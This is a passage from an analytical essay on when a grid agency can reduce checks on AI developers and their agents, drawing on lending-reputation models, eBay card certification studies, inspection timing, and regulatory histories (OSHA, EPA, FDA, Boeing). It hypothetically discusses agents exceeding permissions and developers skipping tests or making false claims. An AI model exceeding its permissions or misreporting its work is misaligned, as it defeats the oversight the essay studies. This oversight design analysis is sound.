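| *p* | The chance that the gamble succeeds (if it fails, it returns nothing) | 0.6 |
| *r* | What the borrower owes on a loan of 1, including interest | 1.05 |
| *V* | What the borrower's future loans are worth to it, or its reputation value | To be found |

A borrower that defaults never gets another loan, because borrowers with only safe projects never default and lenders won't knowingly lend to anyone else without monitoring.

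A borrower that plays safe keeps *G* − *r* and its reputation value. One that gambles keeps *B* − *r* and its reputation value if the gamble succeeds, and otherwise gets nothing. It therefore plays safe when

*G* − *r* + *V* ≥ *p* × (*B* − *r* + *V*)

which rearranges to

*r* − *V* ≤ (*G* − *pB*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

In the example, the right side is 0.24 ÷ 0.4, or 0.6. With *r* at 1.05, *V* must be at least 0.45. The gamble brings the borrower 0.33 on average now, which is 0.18 more than the safe project's 0.15. But the gamble fails 40% of the time, and failure destroys the borrower's reputation value. If that value is 0.45, the expected loss is 40% of 0.45, or 0.18, which equals the gain from gambling.

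A borrower that always plays safe earns 0.15 on each loan. If it expects to keep borrowing for a long time and values the next period's income at 75% or more of this period's, those future profits are worth at least 0.45 to it. A less patient borrower will gamble unless someone is watching.

Now suppose the lender pays 0.05 to check what each borrower is doing before releasing the money, and catches half of those who are gambling. Borrowers who are caught get no loan, now or later. The lender passes on its cost, so *r* rises to 1.10. A gamble now pays off only if the lender misses it and it then succeeds, which happens 30% of the time. Replacing *p* with 0.3 gives a right side of about 1.03, so a reputation value of about 0.07 is enough.

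Monitoring that misses half of all misconduct thus cuts the reputation value the borrower needs by more than four fifths, because it reduces the temptation from 0.18 to 0.05 and raises the chance that a gambler loses its future loans from 40% to 70%. But the monitoring would fail without any reputation, because 1.10 is more than 1.03, so the lender needs both.

Even in the unmonitored case, future lenders hear about every default, and *V* would have to be larger if they didn't. On the grid, people notice a blackout, but they may never notice that an agent read files without permission. A reputation strong enough to let the agency stop checking for faults that cause outages may therefore be far too weak to let it stop checking for breaches that leave no visible damage.

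### Why checks do most for middling reputations

At the interest rates in the example, borrowers with a choice fall into three groups.

| Reputation value | Unmonitored | Monitored | What monitoring achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or more | Plays safe | Plays safe | Nothing |
| Between 0.07 and 0.45 | Gambles | Plays safe | Changes the borrower's conduct |
| Less than 0.07 | Gambles | Gambles | Catches half of the gamblers |

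Monitoring is worth most to the lender in the middle row. A gambler repays 0.66 on average on a debt of 1.10, so getting it to play safe gains the lender 0.44. In the bottom row, the lender can only turn away the gamblers it catches and put the money into a safe asset that returns 1.05. Because it misses half of them, it gains only about 0.2 per gambler on average. If monitoring costs 0.05, it pays for itself in the middle row when at least 11% of borrowers would otherwise gamble, and in the bottom row when at least about 26% would.

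Diamond therefore expects borrowers with middling credit ratings to rely on banks most. The best-rated borrowers behave well without monitoring, and the worst-rated have so little to lose that monitoring may not be worth its cost. For the grid agency, this suggests spending its audit budget on developers that are good enough to hire but might still cut corners. A developer in the bottom row will skip tests whether or not it expects an audit, so the agency would do better not to hire it. But a lender can lose no more than its loan. If one careless repair could black out a city, catching even half of the careless developers might be well worth the money.

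Monitoring can also help new borrowers get started. Suppose 40% of them have only safe projects, 20% have only gambles, and 40% can choose. All of them expect to keep borrowing for a long time and value the next period's income at 80% of this period's. Without monitoring, those who can choose would gamble on their first loan, so lenders would have to charge 1.38 to break even. Since a safe project returns only 1.2, nobody could borrow.

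With monitoring, lenders can charge just under 1.20, and borrowers who have a choice play safe. By the end of the first loan, 40% of the borrowers who can only gamble have defaulted. Lenders can then charge the remaining borrowers 1.11 without monitoring them, and those with a choice have enough to lose that they keep playing safe. One monitored loan is enough in this example because borrowers who can only gamble default so often. If they defaulted on one loan in twenty, lenders would need to monitor for much longer.

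Lenders can stop monitoring because enough bad borrowers have dropped out for interest rates to fall, which gives the remaining borrowers more to lose. They can't tell from a monitored loan which borrowers would be careful unwatched. Similarly, before the agency stops inspecting Developer A, it should work out what A would lose by cutting corners once the inspections end.

An earlier paper, *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989), modeled lending without monitoring and found that reputation can take time to work when many borrowers are bad. Lenders charge all newcomers high rates to cover losses on the bad ones, which leaves a newcomer with little profit to protect. If 30% of new borrowers can only gamble, few can choose between gambling and playing safe, and the other numbers are unchanged, a borrower with a choice gambles on its first two loans and plays safe from the third.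 It reaches the third loan 36% of the time.

Some borrowers have good records only because they were lucky, though they now have reason to be careful. In many earlier models, newcomers try hardest because they have the most to prove. But if buyers pay every new AI developer poorly because they can't tell which are careless, Developer B could try least in its first contracts, and those would need the most checking.

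### When a trusted developer needs watching again

A borrower that has done nothing wrong can still become unsafe to leave unmonitored. Suppose the riskless interest rate rises from 5% to 10%, and a well-rated borrower values the next period's income at 80% of this period's. Before the rise, it earns 0.15 per loan and its reputation is worth 0.60, more than the 0.45 needed to keep it from gambling. After the rise, it earns 0.10 per loan and its reputation is worth 0.40, less than the 0.50 now needed. It will therefore gamble if nobody monitors it, even though its record is the same.

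Monitoring solves this because the monitored rate would be 1.15, which leaves the borrower with a reputation value of 0.20, more than the roughly 0.12 required. Diamond therefore expects better-rated firms to return to banks when interest rates are high or prospects are poor. Banks then lend to safer customers and drop some of the weaker ones, which outsiders may attribute to panic.

A price war, a failed funding round or a rival's better model could quickly make Developer A's future business worth much less to it. An agency that resumes checks only after an incident would miss this change. It could write the contract so that checks resume if A loses a large share of its customers, runs short of cash or announces that it is leaving the business.

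Cheap, effective monitoring can create a different problem. Diamond shows that it can fail to change conduct because borrowers lose less when they are caught. In the example so far, a borrower that the bank catches gambling never borrows again. But if monitoring caught more than two thirds of gamblers for the same 0.05, a bank could profitably lend even to a known opportunist, as long as it monitored every loan. Exposure would then cost a borrower with a perfect record only 0.20 instead of 0.60, because it could keep borrowing under supervision. A borrower with a poor record might even gain from exposure, since lenders would no longer suspect that it had only bad projects.

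The agency would make this mistake if its only response to a breach was to watch Developer A more closely. Closer supervision is a sensible precaution, but A also has to lose something it cares about, such as part of its fee or its right to bid for the next contract.

### Reputation and certificates among card sellers

Lenders, like the agency, decide whether to pay for monitoring, but in other markets sellers decide whether to pay for a certificate. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, collected 960,029 fixed-price listings of Pokémon trading cards from 60,386 sellers on eBay's US site between June and December 2025. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which buyers can't verify from a listing. A seller can pay a grading company to certify the card, describe its condition without outside proof (for example,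 as "near mint"), or make no claim about it.

Sellers used certification in about 4% of listings, used their own grading in 33%, and made no claim in the other 63%. Kido and Ohtsubo estimated how these choices and the asking prices varied with the seller's reputation and the card's value.

| | Self-grading | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a better reputation on choosing it | +0.054 | −0.052 |
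| Effect of a more valuable card on choosing it | −0.252 | +0.505 |
| Extra effect of a better reputation on the asking price | +0.063 | −0.095 |

The first two rows compare each choice with making no claim. Doubling a card's value raised the odds of certification by about 42% and lowered the odds of self-grading by about 16%. One extra point on the reputation scale, a little less than one standard deviation, moved the odds by only about 5% either way. A card's value mattered much more to the choice than the seller's reputation. Still, sellers with better reputations relied on their own word for more valuable cards, and each extra point raised the price at which sellers switched from self-grading to certification by about 27%.

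The last row shows that sellers with better reputations asked 6% to 7% more per point for cards they had graded themselves, but about 9% less per point for certified cards. The second result is harder to explain. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that these sellers accept lower margins on certified cards to sell more of them, but their model doesn't predict this.

The model gives a reason why reputation should support a claim only up to a certain value. A good card is worth *v*, and a bad card is worth nothing. The share of good cards is π0, and the seller's reputation is ρ, which runs from 0 to 1. A seller who makes a false claim loses φρ in future business, where φ measures how severe the penalty is.

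A seller with a bad card gets π0*v* by making no claim, because buyers then pay the average value. If buyers believe claims, a false one brings in *v* now and costs φρ later. The seller stays honest when

π0*v* > *v* − φρ, or *v* < φρ ÷ (1 − π0)

With φ at 0.5 and π0 at 0.3, the bound for a seller with a full reputation is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71. Buyers can take the seller's word if a good card is worth less than this. If it is worth more, some sellers with bad cards lie, so buyers discount every claim. For example, if a good card is worth 0.9, buyers would think a claim 86% likely to be true and pay 0.77.

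A certificate costs 0.2 in this model, so the owner of a good card worth 0.9 would keep 0.70 after buying one, and does better with the discounted claim. Certification is better only when *v* − 0.2 is greater than π0*v* + φρ, which with a full reputation happens when *v* is above 1.0.

| Seller's reputation | Buyers can fully believe the seller's word up to | Certification takes over above |
|---|---|---|
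| Full | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Almost none | Almost 0 | 0.29 |

These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates from eBay. They also assume that every false claim is discovered, which is reasonable when the buyer soon receives the card. If only a quarter were discovered, the highest bound would fall from 0.71 to 0.18. For an AI developer, the bound may be close to zero for a claim that customers can't test themselves, however good the developer's reputation is.

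Kido and Ohtsubo also let reputation change over time. When fewer than half of a seller's cards are good and certification is unavailable, a seller that starts with too little reputation can get stuck. At the values above, a seller of cards worth 0.5 needs a reputation of at least 0.2. Below that, it lies so often about bad cards that its reputation falls to zero. Certification lets such a seller prove its good cards one at a time, and in this case its reputation grows until buyers believe it without a certificate. *A dynamic model of certification and reputation* (Schaar and Zhang, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, a market that relies on reputation alone can get stuck, and good sellers may have to leave.

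Kido and Ohtsubo didn't follow individual sellers over time, so their data can't show whether anyone escapes the trap this way. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein and McManus (2013) studied sellers gaining and losing the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's UK site. They found that the badge helped sellers with short records more than those with long ones, and that it helped more when few competitors had it. An outside audit may likewise do more for Developer B than for Developer A, which already has customers willing to vouch for it.

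The study of trading cards is observational, so its evidence is limited even for trading cards. Nobody assigned reputations or certificates at random. Sellers with better reputations may also have taken better photographs or stocked better cards, and buyers may have paid more for those. The data fit the idea that reputation makes a seller's own grading credible, but they can't prove it.

The step from cards to AI is much larger. A card seller makes many small sales to buyers who can examine what arrives, and a mature grading industry has clear standards. An AI developer sells a few complicated systems whose faults may stay hidden, and a false claim can harm people who never bought anything. The figures 0.71 and 1.0 can't be converted into dollars for a grid.

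Sellers relied on reputation for some claims and certification for others. The agency can still follow their example by accepting Developer A's word on a repair to a billing screen but requiring an outside check before A changes the software that decides which lines to disconnect.

### How often to check

The agency can also check A rarely instead of never. Suppose A can save 1 million a month by skipping tests, and that only an inspection would reveal this. If getting caught would lose A 200 million in future business, a 0.5% chance of inspection each month would be enough to deter it, which is one inspection every 17 years on average. Developer B has only 10 million to lose, so deterring it would take a 10% chance each month, or about one inspection every ten months.

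A strong reputation therefore makes each inspection a much stronger deterrent, and a small chance of one can keep a developer careful. But the agency also inspects to find out whether the grid is safe. Developer A might skip tests by mistake, or an honest engineer might misunderstand the permissions, and the threat of inspection would prevent neither error. An agency that inspected once in 17 years would discover such errors far too late.

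Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out the best timing for expensive inspections of a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality. The inspector wants both to gain information and to keep the firm working hard. If information matters more, it should inspect at regular intervals. If effort matters more, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment.

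Random inspections can deter a developer from skipping tests when scheduled ones would not. Suppose skipping tests saves A 1 million a month, but A would lose 15 million if an inspector caught it, and an inspector sees only what A is doing that month. If the agency inspects every January, A can skip tests for the other eleven months and save 11 million without being caught. If the agency instead inspects with a one-in-twelve chance each month, it pays for the same number of inspections on average. Skipping tests for a month then costs A 1.25 million on average and saves it only 1 million, so A keeps testing all year.

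However, random inspections can fall too far apart or too close together, and regular reviews avoid both problems. With a one-in-twelve chance of an inspection each month, the agency has a 12% chance of going two full years without one. It might also inspect in two consecutive months and learn very little from the second inspection.

In an earlier draft, Varas and colleagues describe how to combine the two. The inspector keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and inspects firms from the second list at random. After a clean inspection, the agency could leave A alone for some months, then return it to the list of developers it might inspect at any time.

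Random inspection takes some discipline. If the agency feels sure that A is behaving, it will be tempted to ignore the draw and save the money, and A may guess this. Outsiders can notice a missed annual review much more easily than a skipped random inspection. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who wants firms both to comply and to report when they don't. It finds that inspections on a fixed cycle could achieve as much compliance as possible, and that the inspector should suspend them while a firm is reporting its own non-compliance. An inspection then would mostly confirm what the firm had already admitted. For Developer A, a pause in inspections could also be a small reward for reporting a breach promptly.

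The agency can check a trusted developer less often but more thoroughly. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), an employer chooses how to monitor a worker and when to fire them. To keep the worker making an effort throughout, the employer should look for bad news that is rare but informative, and fire the worker if it finds any. The longer it finds none, the rarer and more reliable the bad news it looks for should be. For the agency, this could mean replacing a monthly skim through A's logs with an occasional thorough investigation. Losing a good developer to a false alarm does more harm once that developer has proved itself.

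The agency might instead wait until A's reputation slips before ordering a check, but an early version of *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* by Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas suggests that this gives weak incentives. The paper studies firms that can pay to certify their quality. When the timing of certification depended on a firm's reputation, the firm invested in quality only when its reputation was at its lowest. The paper contrasts this with certification that depends on the time since the last certificate.

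The published version, *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018), adds that firms can fall into "over-certification traps", in which they certify too often and earn little. Suppose a good reputation is worth 4 million a year to Developer A and an audit costs 2 million. With one audit a year, the reputation is worth 2 million after costs. If customers come to distrust any developer without a recent audit, and A has to pay for two a year, the reputation is no longer worth protecting. An industry standard for how often to certify can prevent this. The best standard may be harsh, giving a firm one chance to improve and certify its quality, or lenient, giving it several.

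The inspector's choice of which results to publish also matters. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) examines markets where buyers learn partly by watching one another, and where an inspector checks each product with only a small probability. If the inspector certifies the good products it finds, buyers learn much faster which sellers to trust, and sellers have more reason to build a reputation. If it announces only the bad ones, learning may remain slow and incentives weak.

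The paper uses this result to interpret an experiment with melon sellers, in which different quality labels had different effects. Forgers couldn't easily copy the laser-cut labels, and buyers believed that only good melons carried them. A regulator that occasionally inspects AI developers would therefore do well to publish clean results as well as violations, in a form that developers can't fake.

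### Lowering checks on trusted AI agents

Some proposals from 2026 would reduce checks on AI agents as trust in them grows. An agent might need approval for every action at first and only for some later. This resembles the path of Diamond's borrowers, but an agent has no future income to protect. If the agency removes one of A's agents, A bears the loss. The incentive argument for fewer checks therefore depends on what the developer stands to lose, even when the record belongs to the agent.

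An agent's own record can still help the agency predict how that agent will behave. But if A replaces the underlying model, the agency should increase its checks again until it has seen how the new version behaves.

The agency could begin by inspecting a random 5% of the 3,650 repairs the grid needs each year. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of repairs, it will do so about 73 times a year, and the agency has a 98% chance of catching at least one breach. A fault that occurs in one repair a year has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. If one such fault could cause a blackout, the agency should keep checking every repair where it could occur, however long the agent's clean record is.

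## What happened when regulators excused trusted firms from inspection

If the agency relaxed its checks on a firm it trusts, it would be following American regulators that have done so, or tried to, with factories, post offices, an aircraft manufacturer and makers of medical software.

| Programme | What a firm needed | What the regulator relaxed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Precertification pilot (Food and Drug Administration, 2017–2022) | A good appraisal of how it develops software | Nothing yet, though it planned shorter product reviews | The regulator concluded that it needed a new law |
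| Voluntary Protection Programs (Occupational Safety and Health Administration, from 1982) | A strong safety system and few injuries | Routine inspections | It continued after a critical audit in 2009 |
| Performance Track (Environmental Protection Agency, 2000–2009) | A clean legal record and promises to go beyond the law | Routine inspections and some reporting | The regulator closed it |
| Delegated certification at Boeing (Federal Aviation Administration) | Qualified staff and approved procedures | The regulator's own review of much of the work | Congress tightened the rules after two crashes |

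### The case for excusing good firms

Supporters of these programmes argue that inspectors are scarce and should go where the risk is greater. Daniel Fiorino, who ran the environmental programme for many years, wrote that facilities with strong records need less oversight than others (cited in Coglianese and Nash, *Performance Track's Postmortem*, 2014). Suppose inspectors find serious violations at 5% of trusted sites and 20% of other sites. If the regulator moves 100 inspections from trusted sites to the others, it finds 20 violations instead of 5.

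This argument only requires the regulator to pick out firms that are already safer. Regulators usually also claimed that joining the programme made firms safer. That claim needs different evidence, because if a programme admits only sites with few injuries, its members will have few injuries on the day they join, even if membership never makes them safer.

The selected sites also have to stay compliant after they join, because the regulator has given up the inspections that would reveal if they got worse. Vetting members takes staff time too. If running the programme took as much time as 75 inspections, the regulator in the example would have only 25 left for other sites and would find 5 violations, the same as before.

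### Appraising the developer instead of the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices can be sold in the United States, including some that consist entirely of software. Its legal framework dates from 1976 and suits hardware better than programs that change every few weeks. In 2017 the FDA began to explore whether it could appraise the developer and then ask for less information about each product. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as clearing products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer. The grid agency would like to do much the same with Developer A, whose agents will also change often.

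Nine companies took part, because a federal agency needs special approval to ask ten or more the same questions. According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), agency staff appraised twelve aspects of how companies work, including leadership, risk management, testing and outsourcing. They also gathered 250 measures that companies could use to track their own performance, including complaints, defects, security problems and rollbacks (withdrawing a new version and restoring the old one).

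The FDA learned more from such measures than from written procedures alone. Some companies could show only that their staff followed a documented process, while more mature ones could cite times when their own figures had led them to change a product. The grid agency could similarly ask Developer A which of its agents it changed last year because complaints had risen, and what happened to complaints afterwards.

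The FDA then tried to find out whether an appraisal could replace part of a normal review. It went back over products it had already reviewed, and for new products it planned to compare its usual decisions with decisions based on mock applications that included an appraisal. Every real product still went through the usual review, so the pilot can't show whether patients would have been safe if firms had been excused from part of it.

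The work on old applications showed that reviewers could use either a short statement that a developer was precertified, as long as nobody expected them to look into it further, or a detailed report to study alongside the product. Summaries in between raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. A two-page letter praising Developer A's safety culture would probably be just as unhelpful to the agency.

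The FDA found that reviewers can reuse information about how a company develops software across several products. But an appraisal of the company couldn't replace checks of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and those checks were especially valuable for riskier and novel ones. The FDA needed to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

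On the grid, the agency could assess developer A's testing and incident handling once and reuse the result for later updates. It would still have to check how each new agent behaves on the agency's network and whether attackers could take control of it. Both depend on the product and where it is used, and a developer with an excellent general record could fail either check.

The pilot ran into several difficulties that are weak evidence about whether the idea is sound. The FDA limited its formal tests to a legal route for new kinds of device, and few of the participants' products qualified. Any special rules it set for one of those devices would also have covered equivalent devices from rivals the agency had never appraised. It couldn't make participants provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. It also chose not to set its criteria before the first appraisals,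 and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

The pilot didn't show whether the nine companies made safer software than their competitors, or whether taking part made their software safer. The companies had volunteered, and the FDA's final report doesn't compare them with similar firms. The plan called for monitoring products after they went on sale, but the pilot didn't test whether this would reveal a developer in decline. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and asked for new legislation. RAPS reported that at least one expert felt vindicated, because he had warned early on that the FDA lacked the legal authority.

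### Model workplaces that kept their status

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections, but it still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint from a worker.

Its entry test is fairly demanding. A site needs a safety system that has been running for at least a year, an injury rate below its industry's average, and no wilful violations in the previous three years. Three to five people then spend about four days checking records, interviewing staff and walking round the site. Members in the top tier, called Star, get another visit every three to five years.

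In 2008 OSHA relaxed the injury requirement. Until then, a site's average injury rate over three years had to be below the latest industry average. Afterwards, a site could compare its latest year alone with any of the last three industry averages. Suppose a site has 100 workers and an underlying rate of 6 injuries a year, while its industry averages 4. By luck, it has about a 5% chance of falling below the industry average over three years, but about a 15% chance in a single year. By 2008, 39% of members had fewer than 100 workers, so luck could matter a good deal.

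The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme after its membership had doubled in five years to 2,174 sites. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (GAO, 2009) found that 32 workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. Five of the sites withdrew, and OSHA put five others on conditional status for a year. OSHA let 17 stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths, and hadn't finished investigating the other three. One site kept its Star status after inspectors cited it for ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious.

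These deaths don't show that member sites were more dangerous than other workplaces. GAO's figures imply that member sites employed about 520,000 people in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, so 32 deaths in under six years is roughly one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with a national rate of about four in 2007. But the national rate includes farming, fishing and construction, where deaths are more common, and GAO thought its list of deaths might be incomplete. A fair comparison would use similar sites in the same industries, and OSHA had never made one.

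OSHA instead pointed to members' injury rates, which were about half their industries' averages. If accurate, those rates would be good evidence that OSHA had selected safer sites. But GAO found that 35% of the sampled sites with usable data had reported rates that differed from those OSHA noted on its own visits. One site had reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the injury-rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries. Rewarding firms for low numbers can make the numbers less reliable, and the agency would run the same risk if it cut Developer A's inspections whenever A reported few incidents in a quarter.

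Even by the members' own figures, 12% of sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One site had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had been above average for five years running and was still a Star site. OSHA received these figures every year, so it could have noticed when a member's safety record got worse. But its national office didn't check whether regional offices acted on the figures, and it gave those offices annual targets for recruiting new members.

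It is also unclear whether joining made workplaces safer. OSHA paid the polling company Gallup to study this in 2005, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers. Workers at one site credited the programme with fixing hazards they had complained about for years. Employers and employees at nine sites described fewer injuries and better relations with OSHA in a 2004 GAO report, which EHS Today quoted when reporting the members' association's response to the audit. These accounts suggest that the programme helped some sites, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

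The argument that excusing trusted firms frees scarce inspectors for other sites also looks weaker here than in theory. A four-day visit by three to five people takes 12 to 20 person-days, which is a lot for a site that is supposed to need less attention. Volunteers from other member companies did some of this work, which saved OSHA time but left members partly judging one another. GAO concluded that the programme's growth was reducing the resources available for checking everyone else.

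OSHA accepted GAO's recommendations, and in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) its acting head ordered regional offices to make changes. The programme had grown to 2,339 sites by October 2013. Coglianese and Nash cite a later count by the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, which found that about 13% of members had worse safety records than comparable businesses between 2000 and 2008. That is close to GAO's 12%, and it suggests that OSHA mostly chose reasonably safe sites but was poor at removing the rest.

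### When membership attracted firms that liked recognition

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled Performance Track on OSHA's programme, but it didn't visit applicants before admitting them. Facilities applied with a 29-page form. They needed a clean legal record, an environmental management system, and a way of keeping their neighbours informed. They also had to make up to four promises to do more than the law required, though the EPA never defined how ambitious these had to be. EPA staff helped facilities correct their forms and admitted 75% of applicants.

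Members became a low priority for routine inspections. They could also file some air pollution reports less often and keep hazardous waste on site for two or even three times as long as usual.

The EPA called the program's members top environmental performers. Coglianese and Nash, whose research the EPA partly funded, found no evidence that they were, although most seemed to perform decently. Admitted facilities released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals than rejected ones. But when the researchers weighted the releases by the risk to nearby communities, members tended to pose higher risks than non-members. Members differed from other facilities mainly in that they cared more about government recognition and were more eager to deal with the public.

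An AI developer's public conduct may not show how careful it is. A developer that signs every pledge and welcomes every visitor may be unusually careful, or it may just value attention more than its rivals do.

The application form also missed many problems. When the EPA visited 24 members in 2003, 15 had substandard environmental management systems, though all had passed the application. The EPA may have picked facilities it was worried about, so the share among all members could have been lower. It then began to require an independent assessment of each system, which made such problems less common.

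The EPA credited members with large environmental gains, including saving 2.87 billion gallons of water. John Walke, a lawyer at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, objected that members might have made these improvements anyway. The EPA's Inspector General found that only 2 of 30 members had kept all their promises over a three-year period. The EPA replied that members had kept more than half of their promises overall and that many of the promises had been deliberately ambitious.

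Both figures can be right. If a facility makes four promises and has a 55% chance of keeping each, it has about a 9% chance of keeping all four, so two or three facilities out of 30 would keep them all. The Inspector General's figure therefore sounds worse than it is. But neither figure measures what members would have done outside the programme.

The EPA had limited ways to notice when a member got worse. Members reported on themselves each year, and the EPA visited fewer than a third of them over the programme's life. In 2006 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, identified 14 members that appeared to have broken federal environmental laws at least six times in three years.

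The EPA's Performance Track programme probably didn't free up many inspectors. About half its members held no major environmental permit, so inspectors would have had little reason to visit them often. Running the programme took about 18 people at headquarters and the equivalent of 15 more in regional offices, or roughly one for every 17 members it had when it closed. The EPA estimated that the lighter rules saved each member about $1,350 a year, and members ranked those rules last among twelve reasons for joining. Lisa Jackson, who had dismissed Performance Track as "window-dressing" before she became head of the EPA, closed it in 2009.

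### Letting Boeing check its own aircraft

Boeing had a much larger privilege than the members of these clubs, because its own employees did part of the government's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer must have qualified staff and procedures that the FAA has approved. Defenders of delegation point out that the FAA can't employ enough specialists to examine every part of an aircraft, and that the arrangement lets its engineers concentrate on whatever is new or risky.

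To do that, the FAA has to know what is new or risky. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Many pilots didn't know it existed. The aircraft entered service in 2017, and two crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also found conflicts of interest. Business Jet Traveler reported that in several cases, Boeing employees acting for the FAA didn't pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one of them raised concerns within the company but didn't tell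 the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address those concerns.

Someone inside Boeing had noticed a problem about two years before the first crash, but the person acting on the FAA's behalf didn't tell the agency. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, but an international panel of aviation regulators had also criticized the FAA. The panel found in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

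Boeing also had an enormous amount to lose. The crashes led regulators to ground its best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars (Levin 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). But the people making the decisions had deadlines to meet, and they may have thought a disaster unlikely or assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake. Anyone who only compared the value of the company's reputation with the savings from cutting corners would have expected it to take more care than it did. The agency should remember this before it relies on a calculation of what Developer A as a whole stands to lose.

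The 737 MAX case doesn't prove that delegation makes flying more dangerous on average. Air travel became very safe during the decades when the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. Boeing is also the only American maker of large airliners, so it can't be compared with a similar American firm that lacks delegated powers.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Delegation continued, and in September 2025 the FAA restored some of Boeing's power to issue final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a power the agency had taken away in 2019. Under the new arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

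### What separated tolerable results from failures

None of these programmes had a proper comparison group, and they differed in too many ways to show why some worked better than others. The size of the possible harm probably explains much of the difference. Performance Track may have admitted some undeserving facilities, but each gained only slightly lighter supervision, whereas the FAA trusted Boeing with decisions that could kill hundreds of people at once.

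A regulator also needs ways to learn about problems that the firm doesn't report. Workers could complain to OSHA directly, and its inspectors went to the site after a death. At Boeing, even an employee authorised to act for the FAA raised a concern only inside the company. The grid agency could keep its own copy of the agents' logs and give A's engineers a way to contact it without going through their managers.

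But OSHA often had the facts and still didn't change a site's status, so information wasn't enough. A contract could end A's exemption automatically after a serious breach, and require someone outside the team that manages the contract to approve any reinstatement. No regulator here tried exactly that, but it would address the failure that GAO documented most clearly.

Careful screening of applicants seems to have mattered less than what happened after they were admitted. OSHA spent days inspecting applicants and the EPA read their forms, yet both ended up with some members that performed worse than others in their industry. The FDA's plan to appraise the developer while still checking the riskiest parts of each product might have avoided some of these problems, but the FDA never got to try it on a product that was going on sale.

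## Why a sudden change in capability weakens a reputation

Boeing had built airliners for decades when it added new software to the 737 MAX, but regulators could learn little from that experience about how the software would behave. AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft makers do. A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is so large that the conditions under which outsiders observed a developer's past conduct no longer hold.

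Suppose Developer A has maintained the grid's software for some years without a known breach. Its agents repair one fault at a time, and an engineer can read each repair in a few minutes. Developer A now offers agents that can redesign whole parts of the control system and work for days without supervision. Its staff and good record are unchanged, but the agency may have to trust it less.

### Old evidence may no longer apply

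Suppose the agency was 95% confident that A was careful. It now thinks there is a 30% chance that A's past conduct is no guide to how A will handle the new agents. In that case it would have to judge A afresh, starting from 50%. Its overall confidence is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

or about 82%. At the incident rates used earlier, A would need about seven more clean years to get back to 95%.

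Frequent jumps make this worse. Just after a jump like this one, the agency can't be more than 85% confident in A, even if it was certain the day before. If there is a jump every year and A has a clean year after each one, the agency's confidence still falls from 95% towards about 66%, because at first each clean year adds less confidence than the next jump takes away.

The 30% is a guess, which the agency can improve by asking what has changed at A. Mailath and Samuelson describe models in which a new firm may replace the old one without customers noticing. They add that losing a key employee or a technology shock could have the same effect. The agency could ask whether the people who tested the old agents also test the new ones, and whether their tests still suit agents that work for days.

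Some parts of A's record will probably stay relevant for longer than others. A's habit of admitting mistakes comes from its managers and engineers, who haven't changed. But its record of keeping agents within their permissions comes from the old agents. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that it must judge A's honesty afresh, and a 60% chance that it must judge A's control of its agents afresh. If it was 95% confident of each before the change, it is now about 90% confident of A's honesty and 68% confident of A's control. It could keep believing A's reports but test the new agents itself.

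### The temptation may outgrow the reputation

More capable agents can do more valuable work, so a developer can earn more by making false claims about them. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model of the card market, a seller with a full reputation who makes a false claim gains 70% of what a good item is worth and loses 0.5 in future business.

For a task worth 0.6, a false claim gains 0.42, which is less than 0.5, so buyers can trust the seller's word. If a capability jump doubles the task's value to 1.2, a false claim gains 0.84. The task's value is now above about 1.0, where certification takes over, even though the seller's reputation hasn't changed.

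A jump in capability could also make false claims harder to discover. If customers discover only half of them, the expected loss falls to 0.25, and the highest value that reputation can fully support falls from 0.71 to 0.36. Reputation would then no longer fully support even the task worth 0.6.

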